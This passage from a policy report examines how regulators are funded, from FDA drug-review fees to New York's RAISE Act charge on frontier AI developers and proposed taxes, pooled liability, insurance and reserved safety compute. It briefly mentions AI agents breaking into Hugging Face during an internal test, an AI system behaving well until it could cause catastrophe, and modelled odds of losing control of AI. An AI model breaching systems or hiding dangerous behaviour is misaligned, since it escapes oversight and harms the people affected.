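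Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later even if nobody rushed. But if difficulty explained the whole pattern, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly, and the 2008 study counted those in the safer group. Some doubt remains because nobody assigned deadlines at random. Carpenter himself said that no single case could prove an extra two months would have made a difference.

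Deadlines could be worth having even if the link is real. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of speed may outweigh the harm, and Philipson's estimates suggest they did.

### Was it the money or the deadlines?

Critics of the fees often conflate two complaints. One is that an agency funded by the industry will regulate it leniently. The other is that the industry uses its money to buy particular terms, above all deadlines, which cause mistakes.

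Carpenter's results bear mainly on the second complaint. The two groups of reviews differed in how much time was left before a deadline. Fee money helped pay for both, so industry funding itself can't easily explain why one group did worse.

Time pressure can apparently make drug approvals less safe even when regulators have not agreed deadlines with industry. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where regulators have no formal quotas. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

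Industry money could still make every review slightly more lenient, and a comparison between drugs reviewed under the same system would not detect that. A better test would compare regulators with similar deadlines but different sources of funding.

The funding arrangement also helps explain why the deadlines have such force. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the agency may quickly lose resources as a result. The harm from a poor decision emerges over years and is hard to trace. An agency that has to renegotiate most of its drug review budget every five years has good reason to worry more about missing deadlines than about making poor decisions. In 2008 Carpenter recommended depending less on deadlines and more on "a big increase in full-time employees". Companies could pay for those employees without negotiating how fast they work.

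### Do fees protect a regulator from cuts?

Supporters argue that fees keep an office running when politicians want to save money, because cutting a fee-funded office saves taxpayers little or nothing.

Congress strengthened this protection for drug review by letting the agency collect and spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews. The minimum is based on the agency's 1997 spending, adjusted for inflation, and was $288 million in 2025. If Congress had pushed spending below that level, it would have put well over $1 billion of fees at risk. But the agency spent $399 million of taxpayers' money that year, so Congress could have cut 28 per cent and still met the minimum. If fee spending had stayed the same, the industry's share of review spending would then have risen from 77 to about 83 per cent.

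The agency also had enough fee reserves at the end of September 2025 to fund about 11.5 weeks of work. These reserves help it keep reviewing drugs if Congress fails to pass a budget on time.

But fees protect an agency's income better than they protect its staff. In 2025 the agency collected more in fees than the year before but spent less, and its unspent balance grew by $117 million to $414 million. The centre that reviews most drugs had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle extra work, and its total staff time fell slightly. In 2026 the American Action Forum still listed staff turnover as a major risk to the next agreement. A government that wants a smaller regulator can freeze hiring or dismiss staff while the fees keep coming in.

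### New York's office for frontier AI

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The charge on developers was added late to the bill and is absent from the California law on which New York modelled much of the Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

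New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, if they develop, deploy or operate it even partly in New York. Only "large" frontier developers pay fees, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly qualify. A business that builds products on someone else's model does not qualify, and academic research at accredited New York colleges is exempt.

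The new office sits within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It has four main jobs.

- It receives reports of serious safety incidents, which developers must send within 72 hours.
- It receives summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.
- It can write detailed rules and fine companies that fail to file a disclosure statement.
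- From 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

The Act does not require the office to test models or approve them before release. The fee therefore pays mainly for staff to read what developers submit, which is a limited form of assurance. It does not pay for safety research or for repairing any damage.

### Dividing the bill

The Act requires the department to charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering it. It does not specify what the shares are proportional to. It also sets no budget for the office and no cap on the charge, so the size of the bills depends on the department's decisions and the state budget.

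The department already recovers its costs from the industries it regulates, under New York's Financial Services Law. Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, while the department's head decides what proportions are "just and reasonable" for banks. In 2023 the department adopted a rule to charge the cryptocurrency companies it licenses too. Premiums are an obvious way to divide costs among insurers, but there are several possible measures for AI companies.

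Suppose the office costs $10 million a year, the amount Congress allowed the federal AI Safety Institute in 2024, and four developers share the cost. Developer A belongs to a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue, $20 billion of it from AI. The other three sell only AI.

| | AI revenue | Group revenue | Equal shares | Shares by AI revenue | Shares by group revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $20bn | $400bn | $2.5m | $2.0m | $8.3m |
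| Developer B | $60bn | $60bn | $2.5m | $6.0m | $1.3m |
| Developer C | $15bn | $15bn | $2.5m | $1.5m | $0.3m |
| Developer D | $5bn | $5bn | $2.5m | $0.5m | $0.1m |

A's bill can quadruple depending on whose revenue counts. The Act includes affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large, but that rule doesn't determine how to divide the cost. Equal shares would be hardest on a company that has just crossed the threshold. A fifth developer with $501 million in revenue would owe $2 million, or 0.4 per cent of its revenue, while one with $499 million would owe nothing. If shares were based on AI revenue, the fifth developer would owe only about $50,000.

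If one developer fails or stops operating in New York, the others must cover its share, because the office still has to recover its costs. Without B, A's bill under the AI-revenue formula would rise from $2 million to $5 million.

### Polluter pays or a payment for service?

Drug companies need the agency's permission to sell a drug, and in 1992 they accepted fees because faster reviews were worth more to them than the money. In that sense, they pay as beneficiaries. The agency insists that the charges are "not a fee for service", since it pools the money and a company can't buy special treatment for its own application, but the industry as a whole did buy faster reviews.

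New York offers AI developers no licence and no faster decisions. They pay because their products may be dangerous enough to need watching, which is much closer to the polluter-pays principle. The charge resembles the special fees that the OECD's 1989 recommendation allowed authorities to charge hazardous plants for inspections. As with the gambling levy, though, careless developers won't pay more unless the department chooses a formula that charges them more.

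Developers will probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but hardly anyone would notice. In the example, $10 million is 0.01 per cent of the four developers' combined AI revenue, or a fifth of a cent a month on a $20 subscription. Most of those customers live outside New York, so people elsewhere would help pay for the state's regulator. British taxpayers, by contrast, fund an AI institute whose published research the whole world can use.

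### Can the payers capture the office?

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Depending on a few large payers can contribute to this. One example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks. The office got its income from fees paid by those banks, and Washington Mutual alone supplied up to about 15 per cent. A US Senate investigation reported in 2011 that the office had identified hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual but done little to make it fix them. The bank collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress later abolished the office.

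Developer B would supply 60 per cent of the New York office's income under the AI-revenue formula. That looks far worse, but an AI developer can't choose a different regulator for New York, whereas American banks could change regulators by changing the type of charter they held. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, for example. A regulator that upset a large bank could therefore lose its fees to a rival agency. If an AI developer refuses to pay, the Act forbids it to operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can recover what it owes. The state is also too large a market for most developers to abandon over a bill of a few million dollars.

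New York has also avoided the five-yearly bargaining that seems to have caused the most trouble in the drug programme. Its charge has no expiry date, so the office doesn't have to negotiate with developers for its survival, and it doesn't promise them anything in return, such as a deadline for reading their reports.

Developers still have other ways to put pressure on the office. They can dispute which indirect costs belong on the bill, or lobby the legislature to keep the office small. They also know much more about their models than a new state office will, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The Act lets a developer agree with the office on a different timetable for its quarterly risk summaries, and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, which the law firm DWT wrote for its clients, suggests that they consider asking to submit them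 less often. An overworked office might agree just to have fewer summaries to read.

A weak federal law that overrides New York's would be the closest equivalent to switching regulators. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the RAISE Act a prime target. Fee funding can protect the office from a state budget cut but not from losing its legal powers.

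## Proposals to make AI developers pay: taxes, pooled liability, insurance and reserved compute

New York's charge covers only the cost of an oversight office. Researchers and campaigners have proposed making developers pay for much more, by taxing them, making them share the cost of catastrophes any of them causes, or requiring them to buy insurance or reserve part of their computing power for safety work. No government appears to have imposed any of these measures on frontier developers for safety reasons, so the evidence comes from economic models, legal arguments and older industries.

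### A tax equal to the expected harm

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could correct an externality. If an activity harms other people, the government charges whoever carries it on for the harm, and they then have reason to stop when the full cost exceeds the benefit. For a risk, the corrective tax is the probability of the harm, $p$, multiplied by its size, $D$:

$$T = pD.$$

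Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of damage to others. The expected harm is $200 million, but without a tax the developer releases the model anyway. If it had to pay a tax equal to the expected harm, it would wait until better safeguards brought the risk below 0.5 per cent. This tax is appealing because it falls as the model gets safer and lets the developer, who knows the model best, choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

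In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to help the people AI harms, and to pay for oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm has to track the harm closely, but one meant to raise money can track profits. They also argue that a tax would be easier to pass in the United States than most other laws, because Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

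Nobody can measure $p$ for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a government would have to tax a stand-in. If the tax applied above a threshold for compute or model size, developers could redesign or relabel a model to stay just below it. A tax on unusually high profits would reach the richest developers, but it would charge them whether or not they were careful. Faivre and Cen also consider discounts for models that do well on safety tests. These would be more precise, but companies might learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

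### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

A corrective tax might fail because developers and regulators disagree about the risk beforehand, even if a government could measure all the damage afterwards. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can test an AI system on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

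The first option is to charge the developer for whatever damage occurs. This works perfectly if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. But suppose the developer in the example thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. It expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, the release makes society $100 million worse off on average.

Charging $200 million in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, would fix the problem in that example, but it would not settle how many people should take part in the test. A bigger test is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it, and at any given tax rate an optimistic developer will choose a bigger test than a pessimistic one. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimists more, if it knew what each developer believed. Asking them wouldn't help, because every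 developer would have a reason to sound pessimistic. Under a single tax rate, tests are therefore the right size only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct orders from the regulator work better. The regulator limits the size of the test, then uses the results to approve the system or keep it off the market. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society whatever the developer believes. A tax can work equally well for the final decision, but only if it takes none or all of the developer's revenue, which amounts to a permit or a ban.

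The result depends on assuming that developers are at least as optimistic as everyone else, and on judging outcomes by society's beliefs. If the regulator misjudges the risk, its orders will be wrong. The model is an argument against relying on a tax to decide which systems reach the public, but not against a levy that only raises money.

### What a 1 per cent levy would raise

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. A 1 per cent levy would have raised $168 million, or about $670 million over a year if revenue stayed at that level. The annual sum is more than the five large donors gave or directed in 2025.

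The company could afford the levy. At an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, absorbing the whole cost would take about 9 per cent of its adjusted operating profit. If it passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 20 cents.

Like Britain's gambling levy, this would not be a corrective tax, because careful and careless companies would pay the same rate. Its value would depend on how the money was spent.

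### Taxes on tokens

Some proposed AI taxes have little to do with safety research. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to final use, so AI that one business sells to another would be exempt.

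The tax is meant to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. Governments generally tax wages more heavily than capital, so a company that replaces a worker with software may reduce its tax bill. Because the tax would apply where the customer is, countries with no AI developers could collect it too. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which run many of the models, check the token counts.

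A government could spend some of the proceeds on safety research, but tokens sold are a poor measure of danger. Faivre and Cen point out that the tax would not cover most of the work of training new models. It also would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test, not selling their tokens.

### A tax credit for safety work

A tax credit would make taxpayers share the cost. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 per cent credit for research on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings except for sensitive details, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

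The short proposal doesn't specify whether the credit covers all qualifying safety spending or only the increase. If a developer raised its spending from $400 million to $500 million, taxpayers would contribute $125 million in the first case and $25 million in the second. Most of the $125 million would go to work the company was already paying for. In either case, a company that then kept its spending at $500 million would get nothing the following year, so the credit would fail to reward sustained effort.

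The credit's best feature is its publication requirement, which would turn a developer's private research into a public good. But the eight qualifying fields include data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, which cover a lot of ordinary product development, so companies would have a strong incentive to relabel that work as safety research. The credit is also hard to reconcile with the strict OECD version of the polluter-pays principle.

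### Companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it owes more in damages than it can pay. As with Superfund's insolvent polluters, this leaves part of the bill unpaid and weakens the company's reason to be careful. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that a large enough catastrophe would make even a frontier developer judgment-proof. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

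In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as for the harm. Weil argues that the developer should be liable even if it followed best practice, because best practice may not be good enough.

Whether this would deter a catastrophe depends on how many near misses come first. If a developer can pay at most $M$ each time, and there are $n$ near misses for every catastrophe, the payments can account for a catastrophe costing at most $nM$. If $M$ is $10 billion, that limit is $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses, but only $100 billion with 10, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

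Weil accepts this limit and adds that even a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend too little on research that mostly helps others, so liability can't replace subsidies, prizes or philanthropy.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The idea comes from the guaranty associations in American states, through which insurers cover a failed competitor's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

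Suppose developer A has $50 billion and causes $200 billion of damage. The formula assigns 50 per cent of the remaining $150 billion to B, 30 per cent to C and 20 per cent to D.

| | Pays | Saves each year if A halves its risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $50bn | not calculated |
| Developer B | $75bn | $187.5m |
| Developer C | $45bn | $112.5m |
| Developer D | $30bn | $75m |

The last column assumes that A has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing this catastrophe. Under the pool, victims recover the full $200 billion instead of $50 billion because solvent companies pay for an insolvent one, as with Superfund's orphan shares. A $16 trillion disaster would probably bankrupt all four companies and leave the pool unable to pay in full.

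A might take more risks if others cover the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay nothing until A has lost everything, so A is no better off than it is now. But bankruptcy could pass A's staff and technology to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers having the others pay earlier, perhaps as loans that A must repay.

### Would rivals watch each other?

The most attractive claim for pooled liability is that developers would police one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. Friedman bases this claim on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

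The incentive looks substantial. If monitoring A cost $150 million a year and halved its risk, B would gain even if it paid the whole cost, and C and D would benefit without paying. If monitoring cost $250 million, nobody would pay for it alone, although B, C and D together would save $375 million. A group this small could probably reach an agreement. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms compete for clients but insure one another through jointly owned companies.

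Access is harder because A would not want a competitor to inspect its unreleased models, and B has no power to stop A from training one. An outside auditor working for the whole pool could protect trade secrets, and Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law. But A still has to let the auditor in. It may do so if the others accept the same inspections, though a developer that thinks it is about to win the race has less reason to agree.

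Pooling could also give rivals a reason to protect each other. Under Superfund, a polluter saves money by proving that someone else caused the contamination. In the pool, however, B has to pay if a court holds A liable for more than A can pay. All four developers would want the court to find that A's model did not cause the damage, and they would want weak liability laws. B might press A privately to fix a flaw but would hesitate to expose it after an accident.

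The suggested formula doesn't help much either. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, so B could lower its share by shrinking but not by being more careful. Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, which would require adding something like audit results to the formula. Rivals would then probably push each other towards common standards, but relying on them to report each other's failures would be unwise.

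### When an insurer would pay for research

Compulsory insurance would give the monitoring to insurers, who do it professionally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm, given that an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or fund research that makes accidents rarer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

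An insurer has more reason to fund safety research if it covers more developers. Suppose the $100 million testing method from the first section would reduce expected claims against each of the three developers by $40 million. A single insurer covering all three would save $120 million, so it would pay for the method. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save only $40 million and none would pay, so the insurers would have the same free-riding problem that the developers had.

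Trout therefore favours one specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The law would make developers buy cover for catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude. It would also stop them from meeting the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that a developer owns and that covers only that developer's risks.

An insurer's incentive to fund safety research also depends on how much the policy covers. A research project that reduces the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points has an expected benefit to society of $200 million. But if the policy pays out no more than $10 billion, the insurer expects to save only $10 million and won't fund the project if it costs $50 million. A law that required modest cover for every kind of AI mishap would therefore produce very little research on catastrophes, even if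 insurers sold many policies.

Trout collects examples from critics of regulation by insurance, who found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers and others encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A monopoly insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but nobody could compare its prices with another insurer's. The owners of a mutual would be the developers it was supposed to discipline, and they might prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, at least until one of them had an accident.

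It is also unclear how anyone would set the premium, because there are no past AI catastrophes to calculate it from. Weil notes that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a system was likely to do before they could decide how much cover to require. An insurer would have a strong reason to fund better ways of measuring the danger, but if its policies were renewed every year, it would have less reason to fund research that might produce results in 20 years.

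### Reserving computing power

Safety researchers inside a frontier developer may need chips more than money, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. A law could reserve some of the developer's chips for them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that developers might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving no more than 5 per cent for making models more capable. Developers could also meet the safety requirement by donating computing power to outside nonprofits.

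The safety share would begin at around 5 per cent, low enough to do little damage if companies misused all of it. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, and auditors with extensive access would check compliance. The publication requirement avoids the problem of defining safety research, because a company that used the reserved chips to improve its products would bear the whole cost but have to share the improvement with its competitors.

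However, a publication requirement may discourage researchers from testing the company's most advanced systems, which most need testing, if they would have to reveal how those systems work. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. It would also ban developers from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, since a company could otherwise disguise capability research as sales.

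The AI Futures Project itself points out another drawback of fixed shares. They slow progress most while models are relatively weak, but extra time is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. The Institute for Progress suggests waiting until automated AI research passes a risk threshold before giving developers an incentive to move resources towards customers or safety.

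### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

Gan models where extra computing power for safety should come from. He assumes that one developer starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. He also assumes that, at full speed, going from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI. Both of these figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The catastrophe figures that follow are outputs of the model, not forecasts.

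A regulator in the model tries to minimise the risk without costing customers more than 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received over those 18 months. It also can't delay any step in capability by more than a year, in case a rival overtakes. Value rises with the square root of the computing power customers get, so halving their compute costs them less than half the value. If customers supply all the extra safety compute at a constant rate, their share can fall to

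$$45 \times (1-0.115)^2 \approx 35.2 \text{ per cent},$$

which raises safety's share to 14.8 per cent.

| | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Capability research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | up to 5% | at least 25% | at least 70% | not modelled |

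Doing more of the safety work early, while still taking the compute from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, which is why the third row looks better than the second. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will no longer need at the end of the 18 months. If customers can use most of those chips immediately, they lose a lot by waiting. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5 per cent of all computing power. If customers can use more than that at the end, all the extra compute should come from them. If they can use less, some should come from capability research too. The third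 row shows the best constant split if customers can never use more than 45 per cent.

This answer is sensitive to the assumed square-root curve. If extra computing power loses its value to customers faster than the square root implies, capability research should contribute however many chips customers can use. If it loses value more slowly, customers should supply all of it, even when they can't use the freed chips. Choosing the right curve requires a judgement about how to value services, and Gan does not claim to have measured it.

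The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of the compute, which may be the case at Anthropic. According to its accounts, at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers, leaving at least 73 per cent for everything else. From these figures, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 per cent.

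The AI Futures Project would take far more from capability research than Gan's regulator does in any row of the table, mainly because it wants to slow progress as well as fund safety work. Gan treats delay as a drawback and limits it to a year. Someone who thinks a rival is far behind, or would also slow down, will find that limit too strict.

Gan's model also contains no prices and measures customers' losses as lost services. A developer that moved chips from customers to safety research might raise its prices, accept lower profits or buy more chips, and the model can't show which it would do or who would end up poorer.
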